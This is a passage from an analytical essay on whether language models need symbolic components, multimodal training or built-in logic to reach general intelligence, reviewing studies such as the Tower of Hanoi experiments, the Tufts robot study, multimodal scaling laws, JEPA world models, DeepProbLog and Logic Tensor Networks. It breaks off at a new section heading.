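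A more drastic remedy is to do away with the long text. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split Hanoi into single moves and gave each one to a fresh call of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. Their software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability:

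p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When p is 99% and k is 4, about one move in 100 million is wrong, so a run with twenty disks succeeds about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues report more than a million moves without an error, using fairly small models with no special training in reasoning.

This result depends on people having divided the task into steps beforehand. The wrong answers must also vary, because voting will confirm a mistake that the model makes every time it sees a certain position. Still, the result weakens the argument from failure, since the model works out the moves and ordinary code only counts the votes and passes the position along. Long chains of steps need error correction, but a symbolic solver is only one way to provide it.

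There seems to be no published Tower of Hanoi score for a leading model released in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers Hanoi and eight other puzzles, but the models it tests include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, both from 2025. The test design in *LEAD* (2026) would suit newer models. The model is given the best strategy and must report the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether it chose a bad move or lost track of the disks. Until someone runs such a test on current models, the collapse at eight disks is a finding about models from early 2025.

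It is also unclear how much we can infer about AGI from the collapse. Marcus writes that people who master Hanoi develop more robust solutions, and they probably do understand the procedure better. But AGI only has to match well-educated adults, few of whom could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

### Problems unlike the training data

Errors that build up over long solutions can't explain all of the Apple results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the model never learned a general method. Lawsen's explanation is that Hanoi has a simple rule for every move, while other puzzles require a search through alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the search for 11 moves is still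 tiny. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a robot study from Tufts University, partly avoids that problem because the researchers made the task-specific training data themselves. They had a simulated robot arm play Hanoi with coloured blocks. They started with π0, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements). They fine-tuned one version to play the whole game on the single command "Play Towers of Hanoi", and another to carry out one instruction at a time from a correct plan. The neurosymbolic competitor used a detector to locate the blocks, a classical planner to work out the moves, and small neural networks to pick up and place the blocks.

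| | π0, whole game | π0, given correct plan | Neurosymbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three-block Hanoi | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block Hanoi (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

The neural model's low score on the smallest version of the puzzle, 34%, has little to do with planning. It also doesn't match the pattern in the Apple paper, which Marcus says these results replicate, where neural models work fine on small versions of a puzzle and break down on larger ones. Three-block Hanoi takes seven moves, so a robot that had the correct solution and moved each block with 87% reliability would finish about 38% of the time (0.87^7), close to the 34% that Duggan and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 93% for the neurosymbolic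 robot, which scored 95%. This is only a rough check, since the failures weren't evenly spread and many games ended early, but it agrees with Duggan and colleagues' own diagnosis that the neural model mostly failed at physically reaching and gripping the blocks.

The version with a correct plan is stronger evidence for the same point, because it didn't finish a single game. This surprised Duggan and colleagues, since the makers of π0 had found that breaking tasks into steps improved performance. They also disclose that π0's standard training software applied a conversion meant for a different kind of movement data. They say that switching it off doesn't change the overall pattern, but the fine-tuned robot model fails to move a block two times in five, which makes it a weak baseline.

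The four-block result is better evidence about generalisation. Execution errors alone would have left the whole-game version with a success rate of about 12% over 15 moves, but it never succeeded. It kept opening as if there were three blocks, moving the top block to the right instead of the middle. The version with the plan did the same, although its instructions were correct. Both had learned a routine, while the neurosymbolic robot had learned rules that also applied to four blocks.

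The planner learned those rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking a block and never saw a game of Hanoi, whereas π0 trained on 300 episodes, half of them complete games. But the planner also had labels from a person, as Lorang, Lu and colleagues explain in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. After each demonstration, the person labels the action and says which snapshots show the same arrangement of objects. This produces a graph in which the points are arrangements and the lines between them are actions. A solver then looks for the simplest set of rules that would generate exactly that graph.

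They assume that the graph is complete and free of errors. In a complete graph, a missing line means that the move isn't allowed. Three-disk Hanoi has only 27 legal arrangements, so a suitable program can extract the rules from a full map of them. π0 was trained on examples of legal moves, which didn't establish that other moves were forbidden. The planner did learn the rules, but from cleaner and more informative data than the neural models received.

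Its ability to generalise is also limited. The rules carry over to more blocks, and Lorang and colleagues tried up to seven blocks on five pegs, but someone has to add to the graph if a task requires a new kind of action, such as driving a screw. Marcus concedes that the system is purpose-built and that a general one would have to work out for itself what each situation requires. The neurosymbolic robot used about one-eightieth as much energy in training and about a tenth as much per game, but it learned only to stack blocks.

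The study didn't test replacing the symbolic planner with a general-purpose neural model. Duggan and colleagues came close. They showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal, told it the rules and asked for a plan. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Combining GPT-5's plans with the neurosymbolic robot's movement skills would give a success rate of very roughly 80% (0.84 × 0.95). On that estimate, the symbolic planner adds about 15 percentage points on three blocks, and most of the 61-point gap that Marcus quotes comes from better movement skills. GPT-5 also took about a minute per plan.

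Other robot studies support both sides. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), general-purpose models guided a robot through the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in multiple trials from different starting positions. The models reasoned over a scene graph, an arguably symbolic record of objects and their relations, but did the planning themselves. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tests household chores in two simulated environments. A vision-language model looks around and records a few relevant facts, and a search program plans using an explicit model of what each action changes. This system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one environment and 90.3–97.8% in the other, substantially more than vision-language models acting directly. A small model with this help was more reliable than a much larger one without it. But the larger model also had to infer what the actions do,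 so the comparison shows the value of being given those rules at least as much as that of symbolic search.

### New concepts

Some people argue that language models can't have truly new ideas. Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind and co-founded Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the mesh finer, he says, but small holes always remain. He thinks people keep revising a graph of concepts in their heads, which may be how our ancestors came up with numbers and entropy. A trained model's weights are fixed, so it can only recombine what it has stored. He concludes that a language model has to work with a symbolic procedure whose concepts can change after training.

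Fixed weights don't by themselves rule out new ideas. A chess program with fixed rules plays games that nobody has seen before, and a language model can define a term in its intermediate steps and then use it. Recombining old ideas can also produce a new one. Rudolf Clausius, for example, defined entropy in terms of heat and temperature, which were both old ideas.

Even if Cao is right that invention requires a mind to change as it works, a network that kept adjusting its weights would meet that requirement without symbols. The argument therefore supports continual learning at least as well as neurosymbolic AI. Symbolic systems also struggle to meet this requirement. The Tufts planner could form its own rules from a graph, but people had to extend the graph before it could handle a new kind of action.

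The company's butterfly-wing design, which Claude Opus 4.8 roughly matched, doesn't do much to settle the question. As Transformer points out, scientists have published papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades. Both systems may have drawn on those papers, in which case neither invented anything. A fairer test would take an idea that appeared after a model's training data ends, give the plain model and the hybrid built on it the same amount of computing power, and have experts judge the results without knowing which system produced them. Even then, as Transformer notes, it is hard to prove that a concept is completely outside what a system learned in training.

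### Which "cannot do" claims have lasted

In 2022 Valmeekam and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. By 2024, as Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge, the same group had found that OpenAI's o1 did significantly better than earlier models. GPT-5 continues the trend, with 84% of its plans valid, although Duggan and colleagues are right that a planner that gets one plan in six wrong isn't reliable.

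A more theoretical claim has also weakened. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues suggested that language models lack the capacity to compose functions, which means repeatedly feeding the result of one operation into the next. Theorists have since proved that writing out intermediate steps lets these networks compute more than they otherwise could. When Raju and Netrapalli tested models on chains of multiplications and additions, the models were accurate on short chains and got worse with length, in line with the noise formula. This supports a narrower claim, that models cannot compose functions for very long. Meyerson and colleagues also overcame the limit of a few hundred Tower of Hanoi moves, but they did so by adding voting, not by using a better model.

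The claims that haven't been refuted are mostly about guarantees. The recursive program solves the Tower of Hanoi for every number of disks, and no one has shown that a language model working alone will do so. Marcus also wrote in 2025 that language models can't match conventional software at chess or at running databases. People can't match it either, so these comparisons are a good reason to give a model tools but give little reason to think it needs them to reach human level. He denied, too, that language models are a direct route to an AGI that could transform society for the good. Because he set no date for that claim, waiting can't confirm it, though a success could refute it.

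## Whether seeing, hearing and acting make models more general

Language models learn about the world mostly from what people have written about it, and many researchers think they would reason better if they could also see it, hear it and act in it. Training on images adds skills, such as reading a chart. It would make a model more general if it also helped with problems that contain no images, such as following written directions through a town.

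### How engineers join the kinds of data

Engineers usually build a multimodal model from two networks that are already trained, a language model and a vision encoder. The encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers describing its content. A small extra layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the engineers then train the combined model on images with text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, call this the dominant method. They consider it a drawback that the two networks were first trained separately, on different data and with different goals.

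A natively multimodal model is trained on all its kinds of data from the start. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained such models by turning all the data into tokens. One program compressed each image into 1,024 tokens from a visual vocabulary of 8,192, and another turned each second of speech into 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,000 sounds. A single network could then learn to predict tokens of every kind. The image program loses detail because it replaces each patch with the nearest entry in its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues avoid this loss by feeding in the patches as plain numbers, but their models predict only text, so they can't generate images.

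Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, train one network both to predict text tokens and to generate images by diffusion, which turns noise into a picture step by step. During training, software mixes the numbers that represent an image, z, with random noise, ε:

mixture = (1 − t) × ε + t × z

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The network receives the mixture and predicts z − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the image z. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and moves in the direction it predicts, in 25 steps. Training reduces the text error plus three times the image error, so both tasks affect the parts of the network they share.

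A vision-language-action model also generates robot movements. Engineers usually take a model that already handles images and text and train it on recordings of robots, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movement that followed. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, rounds each part of a movement (such as how far the gripper moves to the left) to one of 256 levels and writes it as a token, so the network predicts movements the way it predicts words. π0, the model that did badly in the Tufts robot study, instead generates short bursts of smooth movement by a process similar to image diffusion.

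How a model combines images and text may matter less than expected. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in attaching a separate image encoder. Models without one performed better at small sizes and were more efficient to train.

### When one kind of data helps another

Two kinds of data in one network may teach it things that carry over from one to the other, but they also compete for its parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues tried to predict which effect would win, using more than 250 training runs on seven kinds of data, among them text, images, speech and code. They began with an existing formula for the loss of a model trained on one kind:

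L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants that depend on the kind of data. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, i and j, they proposed:

L(N, Di, Dj) = ½ × (L(N, Di) + L(N, Dj)) − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (Di + Dj)^β′

The first part is the average loss of two separate models. C is the synergy, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other through the information they share. The last two terms represent competition and shrink as the model and its data grow. When C is larger than the competition terms, transfer is positive, meaning the joint model does better than the two separate ones; when C is smaller, transfer is negative.

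Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate models have losses of 2.4 and 3.0, an average of 2.7, and that C is 0.1. In a small model with competition terms of 0.25, the joint loss is 2.7 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 2.85, so training separate models would have been better. In a large model where competition has fallen to 0.04, the joint loss is 2.64, which is lower than the separate models' average.

For speech and text, the formula predicted a break-even point of about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. This was a good prediction, since they had fitted the formula to models with at most 6.7 billion parameters.

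The formula has two weaknesses as evidence for the convergence claim. First, it holds C constant while competition fades to nothing, so any pair of data types with a positive C must eventually reach synergy. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the break-even point to this assumption. Second, it averages over both kinds of data, so a large improvement in speech would count as synergy even if text got slightly worse. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) therefore extends the approach to cases where transfer between the two kinds of data differs by direction.

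Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data made the model better at generating images at every training budget they tried, but adding images barely changed how well it predicted text. They think text helps image generation partly because the tests give the model a written prompt to illustrate.

Tong and colleagues also found a problem for the feasibility premise. As computing budgets grow, vision needs much more data, while language needs data and parameters to grow more evenly. They estimate that a model with 100 billion parameters needs 14 times as much image data relative to text as a model with 1 billion, and that a model with a trillion parameters needs 51 times as much. A mixture of experts, a network in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), considerably reduces this conflict. When they trained such a network on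 text and images, most of its experts ended up specialising in one or the other.

### What images do for reasoning in text

The same team compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models that received another 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or both. Adding video slightly improved prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse, probably because captions are unusual prose. On a less familiar collection of writing, the multimodal models did slightly worse than the text-only one.

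Benchmark scores are more informative about reasoning than how well a model predicts text. In their July 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of images with text. The average score over 16 text benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and logic, hardly depended on the images. Training with images did improve the models' answers to written questions about mazes and maps, and the improvement grew with model size. But a multimodal model needed between 4.7% and 16.9% more computing power to predict text as well as a text-only model, depending on how much multimodal data it received.

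This comparison has a flaw, because images on the web come with text and the multimodal models had therefore read more of it. Three of the same researchers and a new colleague fixed this in October. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained pairs of models on the same text in the same order, but one model in each pair received blank padding wherever the other received an image. They tested both on written questions only. The largest pair had 3 billion active parameters (the ones that work on any given token) and produced these scores:

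| Written test | Trained with padding | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|
| 15 general language benchmarks | About equal | About equal |
| 15 spatial benchmarks, average | 39.9% | 44.3% |
| Block-stacking plans, all | 21.0% | 27.6% |
| Block-stacking plans, 5–12 blocks | 13.0% | 16.6% |

This is the clearest evidence available on whether seeing improves reasoning in text. Seeing helps with problems about where things are and how they move, but apparently not with reasoning in general.

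Even the spatial gain is small next to the effect of size. Without images, the spatial average rose from 15.1% in the smallest model to 39.9% in the largest, an increase more than five times what images added. Images added 3.6 points in a model with 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points in two larger ones, and 4.4 points in the largest. With only one pair of models at each size, luck may explain some of these differences. On the longer block-stacking problems, for example, one model produced 64 correct plans out of 385 and the other produced 50.

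Of the two largest models, the one trained with padding often produced a legal plan that stopped before the blocks were in place. The one trained with images did this less than half as often, but it was twice as likely to attempt a forbidden move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. Training with images seems to have helped the model represent the goal but not follow the rules. Wu and colleagues point out that training to predict text doesn't enforce those rules, but a symbolic planner would.

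Another way to find out what images contribute is to alter a trained model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between a model's average internal vectors for text and for images. While the model answered written questions, they removed the part of its internal state that lay along the direction of this difference. In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model trained on text and image tokens together, this lowered accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect, and removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of matching design, lowered its accuracy by only 2 points.

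So Chameleon relies on something it learned from images when it reads directions, but that doesn't mean images made it better at navigating. A model can come to depend on something without outperforming a model that never had it. Zhang and colleagues also found a similar structure in the text-only models underlying another family, Qwen, and training on images had strengthened it. Text alone can evidently produce some of this structure, which fits with other researchers' discovery of simple world models inside text-only networks.

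*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026), by researchers in Shanghai and elsewhere in China, makes the boldest claim. It reports that training on pictures of document pages consistently gave better results than training on the text extracted from them, across several models and benchmarks. But the pictures preserve figures, equations and layout that text extraction discards. The gain may come from this extra content, in which case it is stronger evidence that text extraction loses useful information than that seeing improves thinking.

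### What text does for seeing

Transfer from text to images looks at least as strong. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, describes using reinforcement learning on text-only problems to train models that could already handle images. After this training, the score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, rose by 5% to 70%, and the score on a harder version that puts the question inside the picture rose by 12% to 52.1%.

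*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) offers an explanation. It divides what a language model learns about the visual world into reasoning and perception. The reasoning part comes from training on text and carries over to images. The perception part depends more on the vision encoder and on training with images.

Experiments on later stages of training roughly agree. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) found that training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles text, images and sound, on text-only reasoning lowered its perception scores, while training it on sound and video raised them. The best method was to train reasoning on text first and then restore perception with a smaller amount of audio-visual data. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on image problems brought only modest gains unless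 the model already had strong training in textual reasoning.

In these studies, the models learned to reason mostly from text, while images and sound mostly taught them to perceive. The types of data are complementary in a sense, since each supplies something that the other supplies poorly. But this is a problem for the hope that adding senses will fix models' reasoning.

### The grounding argument

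The older argument that models need perception is philosophical. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that words have to connect at some point to things people perceive and do. A language model can be trained on many descriptions of hot stoves without ever touching one. Tong and colleagues begin their paper with a version of this argument. They describe text as a "lossy compression of reality" and say that language models learn only from the shadows on the wall of Plato's cave.

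If the argument is right, images should help most with knowledge of the physical world. *More Than Seeing* only partly supports this. Averaged over the largest model's training, images added 2.9 points for locating objects, 3.0 for navigation and 5.2 for planning. The average gain was close to zero for physical common sense, which one would expect to benefit as much as anything. By the end of training, however, images helped in every task group. Larger models got much better at physical common sense with or without images, apparently because people have written down much of what they know about objects.

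Text also carries more information about the world than the dictionary comparison implies. Millions of people who can see and touch wrote the training data, and the patterns in their sentences reflect what they saw. People who are blind from birth learn a surprising amount about colour from conversation. They show that a mind can be fully general without sight, one of the senses the convergence claim requires. They aren't a counterexample to grounding in general, because they have other senses and a body.

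A defender of grounding can reply that benchmark scores don't measure understanding, and that a model might pass every test without meaning anything by its words. This may be true, but then the argument is no longer about whether a system can match people at cognitive tasks, which is what AGI means here. The grounding argument is relevant to the convergence claim only if ungrounded systems fail at some cognitive tasks, and its supporters need to specify which ones.

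*AGI Is Not Multimodal*, Benjamin Spiegel's 2025 essay in The Gradient, treats multimodal models as the clearest example of people mistaking the success of scaling for a path to AGI. Spiegel wants AI to start from a body that interacts with its surroundings, with seeing and speaking developing out of that interaction. He thinks an AGI would have to cope with physical work such as repairing a car. On this view, a collection of photographs is only another set of records, and combining more kinds of record won't produce understanding.

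Spiegel is right that looking at pictures isn't acting, and his essay gives good reason to doubt that the combination is sufficient for AGI. But his alternative, learning mainly by interacting with the world, has produced little so far. No agent trained that way can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model, and the robot models that cope best with new instructions, such as RT-2 and π0, started from networks trained on text and images from the web.

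### Answering without looking

A more basic doubt is whether multimodal models use their images at all. *MIRAGE* (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models often described an image that wasn't there and reasoned from the description. On average they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical ones near the top.

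These percentages are accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it, so correct guesses make them look a little worse than they are. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses at random without it would still keep 31% of its accuracy. But 70–80% is far more than guessing would produce. Many questions can evidently be answered from their wording, or have answers that are likely for any picture of that type.

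*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found more variation. Across ten subject areas, 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five models, a figure that overstates what any single model can do. The gain from adding the image ranged from 1.2 points in one area to 77.3 in another. So the models do use the image when they need to, but the tests in some areas hardly require it. The paper attributes the invented pictures to training. The training data always include any image that a question mentions, so models don't learn to say when one is missing. The language part is also already good when joint training starts, which leaves little error for the vision part to correct.

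These results weaken some of the evidence on both sides. A high score on a visual benchmark is poor evidence of grounding unless the developers also report the score without images. Mistral's result has the same weakness, since a model that reasons better in text may only have become better at working out answers from the question alone. The padding experiment doesn't have this problem, because its questions never included images.

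### Whether to predict pixels or abstractions

People who agree that AI has to learn from video disagree about what it should predict. Yann LeCun wants AI to learn from video but thinks that generating pixels or tokens is the wrong goal, which puts the multimodal part of the convergence claim in conflict with the generative part. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a world-model company.

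Suppose a model watches a car drive past a tree on a windy day and has to predict the next second of video. The car's path is easy to predict and worth knowing, but the flutter of each leaf is neither. A model that has to produce every pixel must deal with the leaves as well, and there are a lot of leaves. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In simplified form, the two training objectives are:

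generative loss = distance(predicted pixels, actual pixels)

JEPA loss = distance(P(E(visible part)), E′(hidden part))

E is an encoder that turns the visible part of a video into a vector, and P is a predictor. E′, a slowly updated copy of E, encodes the hidden part. The model predicts this encoding rather than the hidden pixels, so its encoder can ignore the leaves. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as learning "what aspects of the future are predictable and relevant".

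Because the encoder is free to ignore things, it could learn to give the same vector for every video, which would make prediction trivially easy but the encoder useless. The slowly changing copy, E′, is there to prevent this. Training adjusts E and P but doesn't directly adjust E′. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because training can't change the actual pixels.

The best-known test of the idea is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), in which Meta researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. The model then identified movements in short clips, such as pushing something from left to right, with 77.3% accuracy, and set a record at predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next. The researchers also trained a version for robots on less than 62 hours of recordings without task labels or rewards.

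To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The model predicts the results of various possible movements, and the software picks the movements whose predicted result is closest to the picture. This worked on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. Meta reported success rates of 65–80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them down elsewhere. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from general competence, because most household jobs involve more than moving one object and people don't usually have a picture of the finished job.

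Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, is the leading example of the opposite approach. It generates a world from a written description, and a user can move through that world in real time at 24 frames a second. DeepMind acknowledged that the world stayed consistent for only a few minutes, that the user could perform only a narrow range of actions, and that the model had difficulty with several independent characters interacting. It also couldn't reproduce real places accurately or reliably show legible writing.

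Most of these faults don't obviously come from predicting pixels, so the list doesn't clearly support LeCun. The narrow range of actions may reflect the training data, and long memory is hard for any kind of model. V-JEPA 2's robot version also planned short movements, so nobody had shown that it would stay accurate for an hour.

The builders of generative world models defend them on practical grounds. DeepMind presents Genie 3 as a way to train other AI agents in an unlimited supply of simulated worlds, and calls such models a stepping stone to AGI. An agent with a camera needs images to learn from. People can also watch a generated video and notice errors, such as a ball passing through a wall, that they couldn't easily find in a list of numbers. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, generates three-dimensional scenes for people to explore.

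There is also the technical reply that a diffusion model only has to produce one plausible arrangement of leaves, which is much easier than guessing the position of every leaf correctly. And nobody knows in advance which details will matter. A repair robot, for example, needs to see the thread on a screw, even though it is a tiny part of the picture.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Beyond Language Modeling*, which has LeCun as a senior author. Its network is generative, since it predicts text tokens and produces images by diffusion. But it generates images as abstract representations from a vision encoder, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. This worked better than diffusion on the usual compressed images, both for generating images and for answering questions about images.

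The researchers then had the network predict what a robot's camera would show after a movement, which was written as ordinary text. The network did better when trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of general video than on 100 billion of navigation alone. In another experiment, it did about as well when navigation made up only 1% of its training data as when it made up much more. A generative model learned most of what it needed about moving through space from ordinary video, and abstract representations made it better. LeCun seems to be right that abstraction is valuable, but these results don't support giving up generation.

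The two approaches haven't been compared fairly, though. Tong and colleagues scored their network's planned routes against recordings of real drives, while V-JEPA 2 controlled real robot arms. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same video with the same computing power, connect them to the same robot, and give them tasks that take more than a few minutes.

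## Building logic into neural networks

One network can learn from text, images and sound together because engineers can turn all of them into tokens or vectors. Logic is harder to add because a network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, whereas a system either follows a logical rule or breaks it. Tight integration, the hardest test of the feasibility premise, tries to solve this problem by putting rules into the network itself or into the loss that training reduces.

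### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) added neural networks to ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic facts and rules. Its best-known example is the addition of two handwritten digits. The training data are pairs of images labelled with the correct sum but not with the individual digits. A network processes each image separately and assigns a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The programmers supply a one-line rule that the sum is the first digit plus the second.

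The program then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that would give a particular sum, s. If p1 and p2 are the network's probabilities for the two images, then:

P(sum = s) = Σ p1(i) × p2(s − i), over every digit i for which s − i is also a digit

Suppose the first image looks like a 1 or a 7, with p1(1) = 0.6 and p1(7) = 0.4, and the second looks like a 2 or a 5, with p2(2) = 0.7 and p2(5) = 0.3. The possible sums are 3 (probability 0.42), 6 (0.18), 9 (0.28) and 12 (0.12). If the label is 3, only 1 + 2 fits, so the program assigns the correct sum a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The loss is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. It would be zero if the program assigned the correct sum a probability of 1.

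The next step is to work out how the loss would change if each probability changed slightly. The formula contains only multiplication and addition, so this is ordinary calculus:

change in loss per unit of p1(1) = −p2(2) / P(sum = 3) = −0.7 / 0.42 ≈ −1.67

For p2(2) the figure is −0.6 / 0.42, or about −1.43. Both figures are negative, so raising either probability lowers the loss. The probabilities for an image add up to 1, so a higher probability for the 1 means a lower one for the 7. Backpropagation, the standard method of tracing an error back through a network's layers, then adjusts the parameters. The network learns to read single digits this way, although nobody has labelled any individual digit.

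When several pairs of digits fit the label, training weights each pair by the probability the network gives it. Suppose another pair of images has the label 8. The network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, and gives the second image 30% and 70% for the same digits. The pair 1 + 7 then has a probability of 0.42 and 7 + 1 has 0.12, so 1 + 7 accounts for 78% of the total. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence that the first image is a 1 from 60% towards 78%, rather than 100%. Other examples resolve the ambiguity, because a pair with the label 0 must be two zeros, and once the network can recognise a zero, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs with the label 1.

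Manhaeve and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary image network that had to pick one of the 19 possible sums directly. Their system was more accurate and learned faster. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program, which the ordinary network couldn't do. It was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers, because one misread digit makes the answer wrong. In a sorting task, the system trained on lists of two to six numbers and then sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Much of the credit goes to the people who wrote the programs, since the sorting program was complete except for the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers.

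### Truth as a number between 0 and 1

Another approach is to make truth itself a matter of degree. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, proposed a logic in which every statement has a truth value from 0 to 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these definitions, where a and b are truth values:

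not a = 1 − a

a and b = a × b

a or b = a + b − a × b

if a then b = 1 − a + a × b

One example classifies crabs as blue or orange and as male or female. A network receives five body measurements for each crab and gives a truth value to each of the four labels. The designers add the rules that no crab is both blue and orange and that no crab is both male and female. If the network gives a crab 0.9 for blue and 0.2 for orange, "blue and orange" has a truth value of 0.18, so the rule against it has a truth value of 0.82.

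The rule has to hold for every crab, which calls for a smooth version of "for all":

for all = 1 − (average of (1 − a)^p)^(1/p)

Suppose the rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for three crabs. The plain average is 0.7. The formula gives 0.59 when p is 2 and 0.44 when p is 5, and the result approaches the lowest value, 0.3, as p rises. The designers choose p according to how many exceptions they will tolerate. The software combines the truth values of all the rules and labelled examples into one satisfaction score, and the loss is 1 minus that score. The rules save some labelling, because nobody has to list the crabs that aren't orange.

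Smooth logic doesn't behave quite like ordinary logic. "The crab is blue or it isn't" should always be true, but if "blue" has a value of 0.5, the whole statement gets only 0.75. Also, "if a then b" is completely true whenever a is 0, so a network could satisfy "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" by never classifying a crab as blue. The labelled blue crabs are meant to prevent this. Another problem is that "a and b" gives no learning signal when both values are 0, because a small change in one of them leaves the product at 0. Badreddine and colleagues solve this by moving the values slightly away from 0 and 1 before combining them.

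The finished network can also break its rules, because they only shape its training. DeepProbLog applies the addition rule every time it runs, so its arithmetic is always right for the digits it has read. Using rules only during training may be good enough for some uses. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), for example, applies the method to loan applications, where the network learns to give "approved" a value near 1 for successful applications and near 0 for the rest.

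### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that symbolic reasoning is difficult to reconcile with the best learning methods, because those methods depend on gradients (the "change in loss" figures calculated above) and gradients require every component to be differentiable.

If he means that the two can't work together at all, the digit example shows that he is wrong. Addition jumps from one whole number to the next, but the probability of a correct sum changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. Abductive learning shows that the symbolic part doesn't have to be differentiable either, and Marra and colleagues describe other methods that avoid this requirement. In one, EM-NeSy, an inference program calculates how likely each symbol is, given the right answer, and the network trains on those likelihoods as if they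 were labels. The 78% in the digit example is a label of this kind. When the inference is exact, the method gives the same gradient as differentiating the whole system. Another method reruns a solver on slightly altered inputs and uses the differences between its answers to estimate which way to adjust the network.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. The network learned to read digits through gradient-based training, but a person wrote the addition rule. LeCun wants machines to learn to reason, and a system hasn't done that if people supplied its reasoning.

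LeCun's new role at Logical Intelligence, a company working on reasoning, is poor evidence that he has changed his mind about symbolic AI. Marcus reported in January 2026 that LeCun had joined the company, which announced that month that he would be the founding chair of its technical research board while also running his own company. Logical Intelligence described its model as energy-based, meaning that the model scores possible answers and searches for the one with the best score. LeCun has argued for energy-based models for about twenty years, and engineers train them with gradients.

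### Getting rules out of a trained network

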